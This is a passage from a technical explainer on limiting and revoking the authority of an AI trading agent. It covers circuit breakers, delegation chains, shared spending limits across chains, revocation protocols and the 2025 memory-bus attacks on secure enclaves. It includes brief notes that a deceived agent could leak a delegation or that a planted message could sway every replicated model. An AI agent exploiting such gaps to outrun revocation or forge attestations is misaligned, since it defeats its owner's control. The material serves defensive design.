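Even 20 minutes is too slow for an attack that takes a single transaction. A circuit breaker is code that automatically stops withdrawals when a measurement exceeds a threshold. ERC-7265, proposed in 2023, defines a common interface for circuit breakers. A contract sends all its outgoing tokens through the breaker, which counts them. If the count exceeds the threshold, the breaker either rejects further withdrawals or holds the tokens for a cooling-off period, so that honest users get their money later.

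Suppose a pool holds 10 million USDC and its breaker allows net withdrawals of 10% an hour. The breaker blocks an attacker who tries to take everything at once, but one who knows the threshold can take just under a million in the first hour without triggering it. If nobody intervenes, taking 10% of what remains every hour drains about 92% of the pool in a day, since 0.9²⁴ is about 0.08. The breaker therefore mainly gives people time to react.

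A lower threshold limits the loss but causes more false alarms. A breaker that checks once an hour makes 8,760 checks a year. If 0.1% of them gave a false alarm, it would stop the pool about nine times a year for no reason. If a real attack came once in five years, there would be about 44 false alarms for each attack. False alarms would also tend to come during market panics, when honest users withdraw the most and a sudden stop can make the panic worse.

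Somebody can also trigger the breaker on purpose. In this pool, a user with a deposit of 1.1 million USDC can exceed the threshold by trying to withdraw it. This costs little, and the user might profit if the stop prevents competitors from repaying loans or closing positions. Elem and Talmon give the risk of malicious triggering and the effort of coordinating a shutdown as reasons why the lending service Sky, formerly MakerDAO, dropped its emergency shutdown module.

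False alarms would matter much less for Alice's agent. Her account could add up how far each swap falls short of the reference price and freeze the session key before the total exceeds 10 USDC in a week. The price condition alone would allow a loss of 35 USDC. Someone could trigger this breaker by manipulating the reference price, but Alice would only miss some swaps.

If the account reverts the bad swap, it also undoes the freeze on the key, and the agent can try again. The account therefore has to skip the swap without reverting and save the freeze.

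A program outside the contract can measure more things, but it needs permission to use the pause. Under a proposal on Goverland after the theft, Hypernative's monitoring system would be able to pause Balancer's version 3 pools and, in the worst case, whole vaults. The Linea rollup went further in January 2026 with the Credible Layer, which lets developers state conditions that must never occur. The sequencer simulates each transaction before it reaches a block and drops any that would cause one of these conditions. Elem and Talmon write that this produces no false positives by construction, but that is true only if the conditions are right, because a badly chosen one would also block honest transactions.

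### Approving a change nobody can read

Requiring several people to approve a looser limit helps only if they can see what they are approving. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit, although its wallet required several signatures. They had altered the website, made by the company Safe, that the signers used to manage the wallet. The site showed a routine transfer, but the signers' hardware wallets received a different transaction and displayed it in a form that was very hard to read. That transaction used a delegatecall to replace the wallet's code with code the attackers controlled, and they then emptied the wallet.

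Each signature was genuine, and more signers would have added little protection if they had relied on the same page. Alice's brother and accountant should therefore read each announced change on their own devices, using software from different makers. New account code is harder to display and understand than an increase in the daily limit from 500 to 5,000 USDC, so it deserves a longer wait and an outside review.

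A time lock might have saved Bybit's money even after the signers had approved the transaction. If every change to the wallet's code had to wait 48 hours before taking effect, a separate monitoring program could have reported the pending change while the signers believed they had made a transfer. The time lock has to be in the wallet's contract, where a fake web page can't hide or skip it.

Pausing can limit the damage after approvals have failed. Elem and Talmon describe the theft of about $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital in October 2024, which also involved compromised hardware wallets. Radiant's council contained the attack on three chains within 114 minutes and removed the compromised signers about four and a half hours later.

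### Are stop powers worth their risks?

A stop power can be worth having even if it goes unused for years, because a few very large thefts cause most of the losses. Elem and Talmon count 601 technical attacks between 2016 and 2026 in which an emergency power could in principle have helped. Losses totalled $9.6 billion, and fewer than 50 of the attacks caused about 80% of them.

On the other hand, the power is a risk even while nobody uses it, because somebody can steal the key or put pressure on its holder. A simplified version of Elem and Talmon's formula weighs the two sides:

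expected cost = C + p · (T · D + B)

C is the cost of having the power to intervene, p the chance of an attack in a year, T the response time in minutes, D the loss per minute and B the cost of disruption to other users. Suppose p is 5% and D is 100,000 USDC. If a key holder can respond in 30 minutes and a committee needs 75, relying on the key holder saves an average of 0.05 × 45 × 100,000 = 225,000 USDC a year. This is worthwhile only if the added risk of theft, coercion and misuse costs less than that.

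Nobody can measure that added risk well. Elem and Talmon estimate C from a project's market value and the tone of what people write about such powers. The 271 posts they used were almost exactly neutral on average. Their estimate may indicate what a community will accept, but not how much damage a captured key could do. They advise treating such quantities as thinking tools.

Token freezes provide better evidence of mistakes. By August 2026, Tether had released 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses it had frozen on Ethereum and Tron, and Bitquery found that labelling services had flagged only four of the released addresses as illicit. The median time to release was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 on Tron. Bitquery treats the released addresses as false alarms, which is plausible for most of them, though a missing label doesn't prove that an owner was innocent. BlockSec's *1.26 billion frozen USDT blacklisting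 on Ethereum and Tron in 2025* says that Tether can freeze an address at the request of a law enforcement agency without a court order, and that the owner gets no notice and no chance to appeal beforehand.

Circle has frozen fewer addresses on Ethereum than Tether (808 compared with 3,068) but has reversed a larger share of its freezes (27.6% compared with 11.3%). A high rate of reversals can mean that an issuer makes more mistakes or that it corrects more of them. Either issuer's power to freeze addresses can help Alice after a theft, but it can also lock her out of her own account, and her guardian and approval keys cannot override a freeze.

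Stop powers also conflict with the claim that nobody controls a decentralised network. A scan by Bybit, cited by Elem and Talmon, found active functions for freezing funds on 16 of 166 blockchains, and another 19 could add them with minor changes. VeChain objected to its inclusion because its validators enforce a blocklist that its community voted for in 2019, so no single administrator can freeze an account. That difference is important to anyone worried about a stolen key or a bribed official, but less important to the owner of a blocked address, who is blocked either way.

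Wu and colleagues expect the pressure on networks to grow. In their model, as the penalties for a failed freeze rise, an issuer will pay block builders more to put the freeze first, until it becomes worthwhile for the issuer to build blocks itself. It could then get more freezes through in time, but it would also influence the order of everyone else's transactions. The model assumes penalties of at least twice the amount that escapes, and the researchers don't report any issuer that has started building blocks.

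The objections are weakest for powers like those Alice gives her guardian, which affect only her account and which she can withdraw. They are stronger for a pool whose users may not know that somebody can pause it, and strongest for a whole chain, where people can't opt out of a halt without leaving. Sui limited its protocol change to two transactions, but a majority of validators could approve another change for a worse reason.

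## Permissions spread over several agents and several chains

Alice's agent may pass some of its work to other agents, and Alice may keep her USDC on more than one chain. In both cases, several programs use or enforce the same 500 USDC limit, but they don't always have the same information. Total spending can then exceed the limit even though each check works as designed.

### Passing on part of a permission

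Delegation means passing on a permission, in whole or in part, to another agent. Suppose Alice's agent plans the trades but leaves the swapping to others. It lets a trading agent use up to 300 of its 500 USDC a day, and the trading agent lets a helper use up to 100. No agent should be able to pass on more permission than it has, whether in amounts, exchanges, functions or dates. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) uses the common term "attenuation" for this narrowing from one agent to the next.

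MetaMask's *Delegation* describes contracts that enforce the rule on a blockchain. Each delegation is a signed message with a recipient and a list of restrictions. To make a swap, the helper would go through these steps:

1. The helper submits the swap together with all three delegations, starting with its own and ending with Alice's.
2. A contract called the Delegation Manager verifies the signatures. According to MetaMask's *invalid delegate*, the signer of each delegation must also be the recipient of the one above it.
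3. The contract runs the code for every restriction in all three delegations. If one check fails, the swap fails.
4. Alice's account makes the call, and the contract runs any checks that apply to the result.

Because all the restrictions apply together, a careless grant can't widen the permission. If the trading agent allows the helper to use 400 USDC a day on any exchange, the helper can still use only 300, and only on the exchange Alice named.

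A delegation can stay off the chain until somebody uses it. Creating one therefore costs no gas, but Alice can't tell from the chain how many agents have a share of her permission. MetaMask also supports "open" delegations, which name no recipient. Anyone with a copy can use one, and a deceived agent could publish it.

### Two agents sharing one limit

Attenuation checks each agent's permissions against its parent's, but not against its siblings'. If Alice's agent can spend 500 USDC a day and gives two trading agents limits of 300 each, both limits are below its own, but together the two agents can spend 600.

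The parent can prevent this by giving up whatever it hands over. If it has 500 USDC and assigns 300 to one trading agent, it has only 200 left to spend or assign. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating AI agents, splits budgets in this way. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so the parent could have "given" a child −200 USDC and ended up with 700. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, relies on the programming language Rust to prevent copying. Code can split a budget object but not duplicate it, and the compiler rejects a program that tries to spend the same budget twice. Any code that can create a new budget from nothing can still get around this.

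Alternatively, both trading agents can keep their limits of 300 USDC each, with every swap also counting towards the parent's limit of 500. Whichever agent needs the shared allowance first can then use it, but the other may have only 200 left.

MetaMask's contracts should count this way, because MetaMask's *allowance exceeded* explains that they record spending under the hash of a delegation. Every trading agent's permission leads back to the one delegation that Alice signed, so the limit in that delegation covers all their swaps together. But if Alice signs another delegation for 500 USDC with a different random number, the new one has its own hash and counter, and the combined limit rises to 1,000 USDC.

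An owner can also limit how many times agents may pass a permission on. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets a ceiling on this depth at the start of a session, along with ceilings on cost and on the number of irreversible effects, and no agent can raise them. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, uses a maximum depth of five. A depth limit still allows many agents, since five levels can hold 363 of them if every agent adds three more. AESP also has a stricter rule that a human must sign the certificate and policy of every new agent, so agents can't add others when the owner is unavailable.

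### Capability tokens

A capability token is a signed statement of what its holder may do. The agent presents it with each request, so a service can check the permission without looking the agent up in a central list. MetaMask's delegations work much like this.

Macaroons, an older type of token, use a keyed hash called an HMAC. *CAPMAS* (2026), which builds on them, describes how each restriction changes the token's signature. In simplified form:

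s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most 300 USDC")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only until Friday")

The issuer calculates s₀ from a secret. An agent that receives s₂ and the list of restrictions can add another restriction and calculate s₃. It can't remove the Friday deadline, because nobody can calculate s₁ from s₂. A service verifies the token by repeating the calculation from the beginning.

A service needs a macaroon's secret key to check it, and anyone who has that key can also forge tokens. Smart contracts therefore can't use macaroons, because everybody can read a contract's data. Biscuits, a newer type of token, use public-key signatures, so a contract or any other outsider can check them without being able to create them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest building delegation tokens for AI agents on either type.

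*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes such a system, built on Biscuit tokens. The owner signs the token's first block, which sets the scope, budget, expiry date and maximum depth. Each agent that passes the permission on adds a signed block of 340 to 380 bytes, and verification fails if an added block would widen the scope. In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

However, the budget in an AIP token is only a ceiling, and the token doesn't change when the agent spends money, so its signature can prove the limit but not how much of it is left. An agent with a token for 100 USDC could spend 1,000 USDC by presenting it ten times, unless the service keeps a running total. Even then, the agent could present copies to ten services that don't share their totals.

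### Stopping a whole branch

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of agents arranging a holiday. A user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 of it. Other agents handle hotels, restaurants and local transport. The user can stop all of them by revoking the coordinator's token, because any service that follows the chain of grants back to the user will find that this token has been revoked.

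Revocation works only if the service checks whether a token has been revoked. A token that a service can verify without contacting anyone is fast to use but very hard to revoke, because its signatures stay valid. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore accept the delay of querying an online service. Giving tokens a short lifetime also limits the damage.

Checking for revoked ancestors every time an agent uses a grant is more reliable than sending each agent a stop message. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes a descendant agent that is offline when its ancestor loses its authority and later returns with an old grant that still looks valid.

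Alice can easily do this from her account by disabling the delegation she signed. Every later swap that depends on it fails, because the Delegation Manager has to check that delegation each time. She doesn't need to know which agents received a share.

### A worker with authority from two owners

Suppose Alice and Ben run a small firm, and either may authorise agents to trade from the firm's account. Alice's planning agent and Ben's planning agent both use the same trading agent, which has a helper. If Alice withdraws the delegation to her planning agent and the system cuts off the whole branch below it, the trading agent and its helper stop working for Ben as well. If the system leaves that branch active, the trading agent may carry out orders it accepted under the authority Alice has withdrawn.

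Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for the part of this problem that concerns who keeps working. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegations connects it to an owner. The agents that lose their authority are:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the set of all delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and "reach" means every agent that some chain connects to an owner. The backslash means "without". Before Alice withdraws e, both planning agents, the trading agent and the helper are all connected to an owner. Afterwards, no chain leads to Alice's planning agent, but the trading agent and the helper are still connected through Ben, so T(e) contains only Alice's planning agent. If Ben's planning agent had never delegated to the trading agent, T(e) would also contain the trading agent and its helper.

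The rule also applies when another company runs the helper, because a revocation that covers only the first company's records would not affect that helper.

When several delegations are revoked at once, a program has to remove all of them before it checks which agents are still connected. Suppose an attacker has taken over the trading agent, and Alice and Ben both revoke the delegations that their planning agents gave it. Neither revocation alone disconnects any agent, because the other delegation remains. A program that lists the agents disconnected by each revocation separately and then combines the lists would therefore stop no agent, although the trading agent and its helper no longer have any valid authority. In random networks, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 combinations.

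They also recorded 500 runs of multi-agent workflows and replayed 1,960 single withdrawals:

| Method | Exactly the right agents stopped | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None in these tests |
| Cut off everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% | Stops shared agents that still have authority |
| Cut off only agents in the same company's records | 49.0% | Misses agents elsewhere |

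VERA's own rule defined the right answers, so the perfect score shows that the software applies the rule correctly, not that owners would agree with it. The 500 runs also covered only 25 different cases, each repeated 20 times, and 13 of those cases contained an agent with more than one parent.

VERA's evidence is more useful than its score. A service receives the list of stopped agents and signed proofs that all the others still have a valid path, so it doesn't need the full network of delegations. A dishonest sender could try to get the trading agent stopped by leaving out the delegation from Ben's planning agent. To prevent this, each agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, and the service compares this list with the evidence it received. Checking the proof for a network of 2,000 agents took about half a second, which is fast enough for a server,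 but checking all those signatures in a smart contract would cost gas.

The rule fits only if either owner's approval is enough. If the firm's account required both Alice and Ben to approve, the trading agent should stop as soon as one of them withdraws. If they had separate accounts, Alice's account would stop accepting the agent, without affecting Ben's. VERA also doesn't cover how revocations are communicated, or what happens to work agents have already begun.

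### One limit on three chains

Suppose Alice spreads her 20,000 USDC over three chains, with 10,000 on Ethereum and 5,000 each on the rollups Arbitrum One and Base. She sets up the same account contract on each chain, with a limit of 500 USDC a day. Her agent can swap 1,500 USDC a day in total, because each contract counts only its own swaps.

Over 30 days, the agent could move at most 15,000 USDC on a single chain, leaving 5,000 out of its reach. With three copies of the limit, it can empty both rollup accounts in ten days and the Ethereum account in 20, even though every contract enforces its rule.

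#### Splitting the limit

Alice can divide the 500 USDC into 200 for Ethereum and 150 for each rollup. The total then holds even if the chains never exchange a message. But her agent can no longer make a 400 USDC swap anywhere, and if all the good trades are on Base, 350 USDC of the allowance goes unused every day.

Moving part of the allowance between chains helps, but the steps have to happen in the right order. Zhu and Wang (2026) study this problem for agents in general in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Suppose Alice wants to move 100 USDC of the daily allowance from Ethereum to Base. The Ethereum account first lowers its share from 200 to 100 USDC, then sends a message to Base. While the message is in transit, neither account may spend that 100 USDC.

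If no confirmation arrives within an hour, it still isn't safe for the Ethereum account to take back the 100 USDC, because the message may only be late. If the account takes the 100 back and the message then arrives, Base raises its share to 250, and the total becomes 200 + 150 + 250 = 600 USDC. A longer wait doesn't solve this, because a lost message and a slow one look the same from Ethereum. The safe choice is to leave the 100 USDC unused until there is proof that Base has not accepted the transfer and never will.

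#### Keeping one master ledger

Instead, a contract on Ethereum could keep the only counter. The agent reserves 400 USDC there, the contract sends an approval to Base, and the agent makes the swap when the approval arrives. The agent can submit its request on Ethereum directly, so only the approval has to travel between the chains.

The agent can use the whole allowance on any chain, and the total stays correct. However, each swap on a rollup has to wait for a message, and if messages stop, the agent can't make those swaps. This would be acceptable for Alice's one swap a day but useless for an agent that pays for data every two seconds. The ledger also has to keep counting a reservation until it gets proof that the agent hasn't used it and no longer can, for the same reason as with the transfer to Base.

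#### Letting one signer count

A signing service that handles all three chains can add up the swaps before it signs them. The agent gets a quick answer and can use the whole 500 USDC on any chain. But the overall limit is then only as reliable as the service. If Alice also keeps a limit of 500 in each contract, a thief who breaks into the service can take 1,500 USDC a day. Contract limits of 200, 150 and 150 would hold the thief to 500 USDC a day, but would bring back the disadvantages of splitting the limit.

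| Arrangement | Most the agent can swap in a day | Wait before a swap on a rollup | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit on each chain | 1,500 USDC | None | No common total |
| Split limit | 500 USDC | None | Unused shares on the wrong chain |
| Master ledger on Ethereum | 500 USDC | Minutes | Stops when messages stop |
| One signer | 500 USDC, if the signer is honest | Very short | A break-in removes the common total |

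Better messaging between chains can't entirely remove this conflict. Suppose two chains both record that an agent has 500 USDC left to spend, and then the connection between them fails. If both chains allow the full amount, the agent can spend 1,000 USDC, but if both block it, the agent can't trade. Zhu and Wang prove that spending can safely continue on both chains only if each has received its own share of the limit beforehand. The owner therefore has to choose between letting each chain approve spending immediately and keeping one shared limit that the agent can use in full on either chain.

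Standards for spending limits mostly don't address this problem. A forum proposal, *ERC: Asset-Enforced Spend Mandate*, defines checks that a token's own contract would make, including a cap on each transaction. It leaves out caps over longer periods because they need shared accounting even on a single chain.

I think splitting the limit is the best choice for Alice as long as her swaps are small. If she wants swaps of 400 USDC, she could permit the agent on only one chain.

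### Revoking a key on several chains

The accounts on the three chains also keep separate records of revoked keys. If Alice revokes the session key on Ethereum, it still works on Arbitrum One and Base. Her total exposure is the sum over all the chains:

exposure = min(B₁, S₁(D₁)) + min(B₂, S₂(D₂)) + min(B₃, S₃(D₃))

As before, B is the balance, S is the most the scope allows and D is the delay, but each chain now has its own values. With her usual delay of 40 minutes, Alice can lose 1,500 USDC if each chain has a rolling limit of 500 USDC, and 500 USDC if she uses the split limit.

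The fastest way to revoke the key is usually for Alice to sign three revocations and send one to each chain at the same time, without any messages between chains. She needs some ether on each chain for the fees, and she has to remember every chain where the key is valid.

Her accounts could also accept one signed revocation that is valid on every chain, so that anyone, including her guardian, could submit it on all three. Replaying a payment on another chain can be theft, but replaying a revocation only disables the same key there, which is what Alice wants. If she later wants the agent back, she should give it a new key, because somebody could submit the old revocation again.

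#### Sending the revocation through a bridge

Some owners can't sign separately for each chain. The owner may be a contract on Ethereum, for example, in which several people vote on changes. Its decision then has to travel through a bridge, which can carry messages as well as tokens:

1. A block on Ethereum includes the revocation, and the owner's contract hands a message to the bridge.
2. The bridge waits until it considers the Ethereum block safe from replacement.
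3. Somebody submits the message to the other chain, often a program called a relayer.
4. The account there checks that the message came through the right bridge and from the right contract, and then disables the key.

The delay depends heavily on the direction. These were typical times for the rollups' own bridges in 2025:

| Route | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Ethereum to Base | 1 to 3 minutes |
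| Ethereum to Arbitrum One | About 10 minutes |
| Either rollup to Ethereum | About 7 days |
| One rollup to the other, through Ethereum | About 7 days, plus a few minutes |

Rollups can change these times, so an owner should check the current ones. Messages from these two rollups take seven days because Ethereum doesn't repeat the rollups' work. It accepts their results unless somebody proves them wrong during a challenge period, and a message has to wait until that period ends.

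Ethereum is therefore the better place for the controlling contract. If Alice needs 40 minutes to get a revocation included there, and the message takes another 10 to reach Arbitrum One, an agent with a rolling limit of 500 USDC per day can swap 500 USDC on Arbitrum One in those 50 minutes. If the controlling contract were on Base, the message would take more than seven days, and the agent could swap 500 USDC immediately and again after each of the next seven days, for a total of 8 × 500 = 4,000 USDC.

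If a sequencer refuses to process an incoming message, the rollup's forced-inclusion deadline applies.

Independent bridges avoid the seven-day wait. Their operators watch both chains and sign a statement that the message is genuine, often after the first chain has reached finality. The accounts' security then depends on those operators. In March 2022, attackers obtained five of the Ronin bridge's nine validator keys and stole more than $600 million.

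A revocation needs less protection than a payment. If revocations are the only messages an account accepts through the bridge, a forged message can stop the agent but can't take money. The account can also act on a revocation before finality, but a message that adds a key or raises a limit should wait for finality and then for the account's time lock.

#### A shared key registry

With a shared registry, a contract on Ethereum keeps the only list of valid keys, and accounts on other chains check keys against it. For each swap on Base, the agent submits a cryptographic proof that its key was on the list in a particular Ethereum block. The account on Base checks the proof against that block's fingerprint, which it has to get from a trusted source. Alice can revoke the key on every chain with one transaction.

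However, the agent chooses which proof to submit and could use one from before the revocation, so the account must set a maximum age for proofs. If it accepts proofs up to 15 minutes old, a revoked key can still work for 15 minutes. A lower limit shortens this period but rejects legitimate swaps whenever recent Ethereum blocks reach Base late.

An attacker can keep a revoked key valid by holding back the bridge message that revokes it. With a registry, holding back new Ethereum blocks makes the old proofs expire, so the key stops working, which is safer for an agent with no loans to manage. The disadvantage is that every swap has to pay for checking a proof, even if Alice never revokes anything.

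### Proving that the agent has really stopped

Revoking an agent's key on every chain can still leave an order in transit. Suppose the agent has Alice's Ethereum account send a bridge message with an order for her Base account to swap 500 USDC. Alice then revokes the agent's key on both chains before the message arrives. The Base account may still carry out the swap, because the message comes from Alice's Ethereum account and doesn't rely on the revoked key.

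A similar problem occurs outside blockchains. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan. Orders from a cancelled task may also remain in a queue, and shutting down the agent's program doesn't remove them.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a protocol for finding out whether anything can still happen under a withdrawn authority. They call the desired state "quiescence". Applied to Alice, it would work as follows:

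1. Retire the root authority. Every permission under Alice's grant carries a version number, say 7. A central ledger retires version 7, so nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. The ledger also fixes the list of providers to check and of messages already sent.
2. Fence each provider. The accounts on the three chains, the signing service and every other provider on the list start rejecting actions under version 7. Each provider also records which actions it accepted before its own fence was in place.
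3. Account for messages in transit. Every message has a unique number. The protocol has to match each one with a record that its recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.
4. Combine the providers' signed reports into one answer.

The order to Base would carry the number 7. If it arrived before the Base account's fence, the swap would appear in that account's report. If it arrived later, the account would reject it. Without the third step, the report from Ethereum could correctly show nothing left to send, and the report from Base nothing received, while the order was still on its way.

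The answer can be "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell". "Stopped" requires complete reports, a fence at every provider and a matching record for every message. Proof that an order is still open or a message is still in transit makes the answer "not stopped", even if other reports are missing. Without such proof, the answer is "cannot tell" if any evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting never changes either of the last two answers to "stopped".

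Stopping an agent in this sense doesn't reverse the swaps that providers accepted before their fences, and the agent's program may still be running under somebody else's authority.

The protocol also deals with the orders that VERA leaves open. For each piece of work, it records which owners' authority would be enough and whose authority the agent used. If either Alice or Ben could have approved a swap and the agent used Alice's authority, the swap can continue only after a new check under Ben's. The swap must stay exactly the same, so the agent can't increase the amount when it switches to Ben's authority. If the swap needed both owners' approval, it can't continue.

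#### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the protocol in 17 cases, and all 17 had the expected outcome. The most informative cases concern an action that a worker program had already scheduled:

| What the owner did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and got a confirmation | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Also retired the root authority | 1 | Accepted |
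| Also fenced the provider | 2 | Rejected in both |

Confirming a cancellation or retiring the authority centrally did not stop an action that was already on its way, but the fence did. In two further cases, the fence still worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded its data before the revocation. Of the 11 cases that ended with one of the three answers, six ended with "stopped", three with "not stopped" and two with "cannot tell". The other cases tested things like duplicate requests and invalid records.

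The researchers also wrote a separate program to check the records of each case, and its results matched all 17 outcomes. They then altered records in 44 ways, for example by placing a message after the revocation, and recalculated the hashes so that the records looked intact. The program rejected all 44.

These tests were small and artificial. They ran locally, using a file as the ledger and harmless entries in place of payments. They involved no blockchain, bridge or real provider, and the names of outside services were only labels. Most types of case occurred only once or twice, and the researchers chose the cases and alterations themselves. Even if the 44 alterations had been a random sample, a checker that misses about 7% of such alterations could still have produced this result. The tests show that the design can work as intended in software, but not how it copes with a busy network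 or a provider that sends false reports.

The protocol's safety proof applies more widely, but it depends on a complete list of providers and on honest records from each. Blockchains meet part of this requirement well, because they publicly record the sequence of transactions. A report from a chain should still wait until the block containing the fence is final, because the network could replace the block before then. An outside exchange that doesn't reveal pending orders, and offers no way to block them, is much harder to include. Zhu and Wang prove that the evidence from such a provider can look the same whether or not an order is still pending, so the protocol may return "cannot tell" indefinitely.

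## Agents hosted on decentralised networks

A smart contract can check that Alice's session key signed a swap order, but not which program used the key. It also can't check which model chose the swap, what text the model had read, or whether the host had altered the code. The host could replace the model with a cheaper one, and the signatures would still be valid.

Tying an order to a particular program matters most when a stranger runs the machine, as on decentralised hosting networks, where many independent operators rent out computers. There are three main ways to do this. The program can run in a secure enclave, several operators can run it and compare results, or the host can supply a proof of the computation.

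### Secure enclaves

Turnkey runs its signer in an enclave to hide keys from the machine's operator. A whole agent can run in one too, and Alice could set this up as follows:

1. The developer publishes the agent's code, and Alice has somebody review it. Anyone can calculate the code's hash, a short fingerprint.
2. The host loads the code into an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps the host's other software out.
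3. The code creates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside the enclave.
4. The processor signs an attestation containing the code's hash and the new public key. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the processor is genuine.
5. Alice compares the hash with that of the reviewed code and registers the public key in her account as the agent's session key.

As long as the enclave is secure, a valid signature shows that the reviewed code issued the order. If the host changes a single line of the code, the hash changes and the altered program doesn't get the key.

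Enclaves are also fast. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), cites tests of enclaves on graphics processors. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters ran less than 7% slower in an enclave, and one with 70 billion had almost no slowdown.

However, an attestation covers only what runs inside. If the agent sends its questions to a model provider elsewhere, Alice knows which program sent them but not which model answered. The host also controls the power and the network connection, so it can delay messages or switch the agent off.

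The hash is of little use if the developer keeps the code secret. Allen and colleagues describe an audit for such cases in which a language model reads the code inside an enclave and publishes a score tied to the hash. They leave open how well the audit would work against code written to fool the auditor.

### The 2025 attacks on enclaves

Chip makers designed server enclaves to resist malicious software, not people who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a small device placed between a computer's memory and its socket. All three exploited the processors' deterministic memory encryption, which always produces the same encrypted text for the same data at the same address. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that this weaker encryption came with an increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

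| Attack | Cost of equipment | Affected enclaves | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with older DDR4 memory | Tampering with protected data |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Theft of the key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Theft of Intel attestation keys and of other secrets |

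The Hacker News (2025) reports the costs of the first two attacks. Stealing an attestation key is especially serious because the thief can then certify any program on any computer as running in a genuine enclave. Alice's check in step 5 would succeed even though the host could read the agent's key and rewrite its code. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an attestation for an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own.

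Several blockchain projects relied on these enclaves. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap researchers forged attestations to obtain encryption keys from Phala and Secret, two networks for private smart contracts, and could then decrypt contract data across each network. They also attacked Crust, a storage network. With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of applications built with Phala's dstack software and obtained Secret's master key. They also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system for building Ethereum blocks, could read users' pending transactions and trade ahead of them without detection. An owner who sends a revocation privately to such a builder relies on the enclave to stop the operator from reading it.

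According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers carried out these demonstrations on Secret's test network and on a BuilderNet instance that was not in production.

Phala (2025) responded to the WireTap attack on 30 September, saying it had found no evidence of a compromise. It dropped SGX in favour of TDX, which it described as hardened against attacks on the memory connection, but the TEE.fail attack broke TDX four weeks later.

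There is no sign of a fix for existing chips. Intel treats such physical attacks as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

#### Checking where the machine is

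Some projects have begun to check who has physical access to the machine. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that an attestation certifies what code a machine is running but not where the machine is. Secret Labs and several other projects founded Proof of Cloud, an alliance whose members check that each other's servers are in professional data centres. Its first ceremony covered five machines at two hosting companies, according to zkVerify (2025).

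*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simple version of this check. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique number. Alice's software compares that number with the one in the attestation, or in the chip maker's certificate for the attestation, which takes about 5 milliseconds. If the machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

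Secret Labs calls a physical attack in a data centre effectively impossible, but that assumes the data centre's own staff can be trusted. Sakurai's design explicitly doesn't cover attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. Location checks also make these networks less open, because volunteers with computers at home can no longer join. These checks don't stop attacks that need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

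Alice should therefore treat the enclave as an extra barrier and keep only the session key in it, so that her account's limits still apply if a host steals the key.

### Several operators running the same agent

Replication doesn't require special hardware. Suppose five operators run Alice's agent, and her account makes a swap only if at least three agree:

1. All five receive the same input, including the same price and the same instructions.
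2. Each runs the model and signs the resulting order.
3. The account's code counts the valid signatures on identical orders and makes the swap once there are three. (With threshold signing, the operators can produce one joint signature instead.)

Two dishonest operators can't make a swap on their own, and a swap can still go ahead if two operators are offline. In general, 2f + 1 operators with a quorum of f + 1 can tolerate f that are dishonest or offline. If the operators also have to agree on the order of events, as blockchain nodes do, there typically need to be 3f + 1 of them.

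Honest operators may disagree because computers round their results, so the order of a calculation matters. In common computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and therefore everything after it. Two operators might then order a swap of 400 USDC, two a swap of 380 USDC and one no swap, so there would be no quorum.

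Allen and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to use a software library that fixes the order of calculations, so that different machines produce identical results. The other is to accept small numerical differences within limits measured beforehand. For an agent, it may be easier to let one operator propose a swap and have the others run the model to approve or reject it, although they can still disagree in borderline cases.

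Five operators also cost about five times as much as one, and each of them can read Alice's instructions. If all five run the same model, a planted message that works on one will probably work on all of them, and the quorum will approve the bad swap. Using different models reduces this risk but makes honest operators disagree more often.

### Proofs of computation

A proof lets a contract check one operator's result without repeating the whole computation.

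#### Cryptographic proofs

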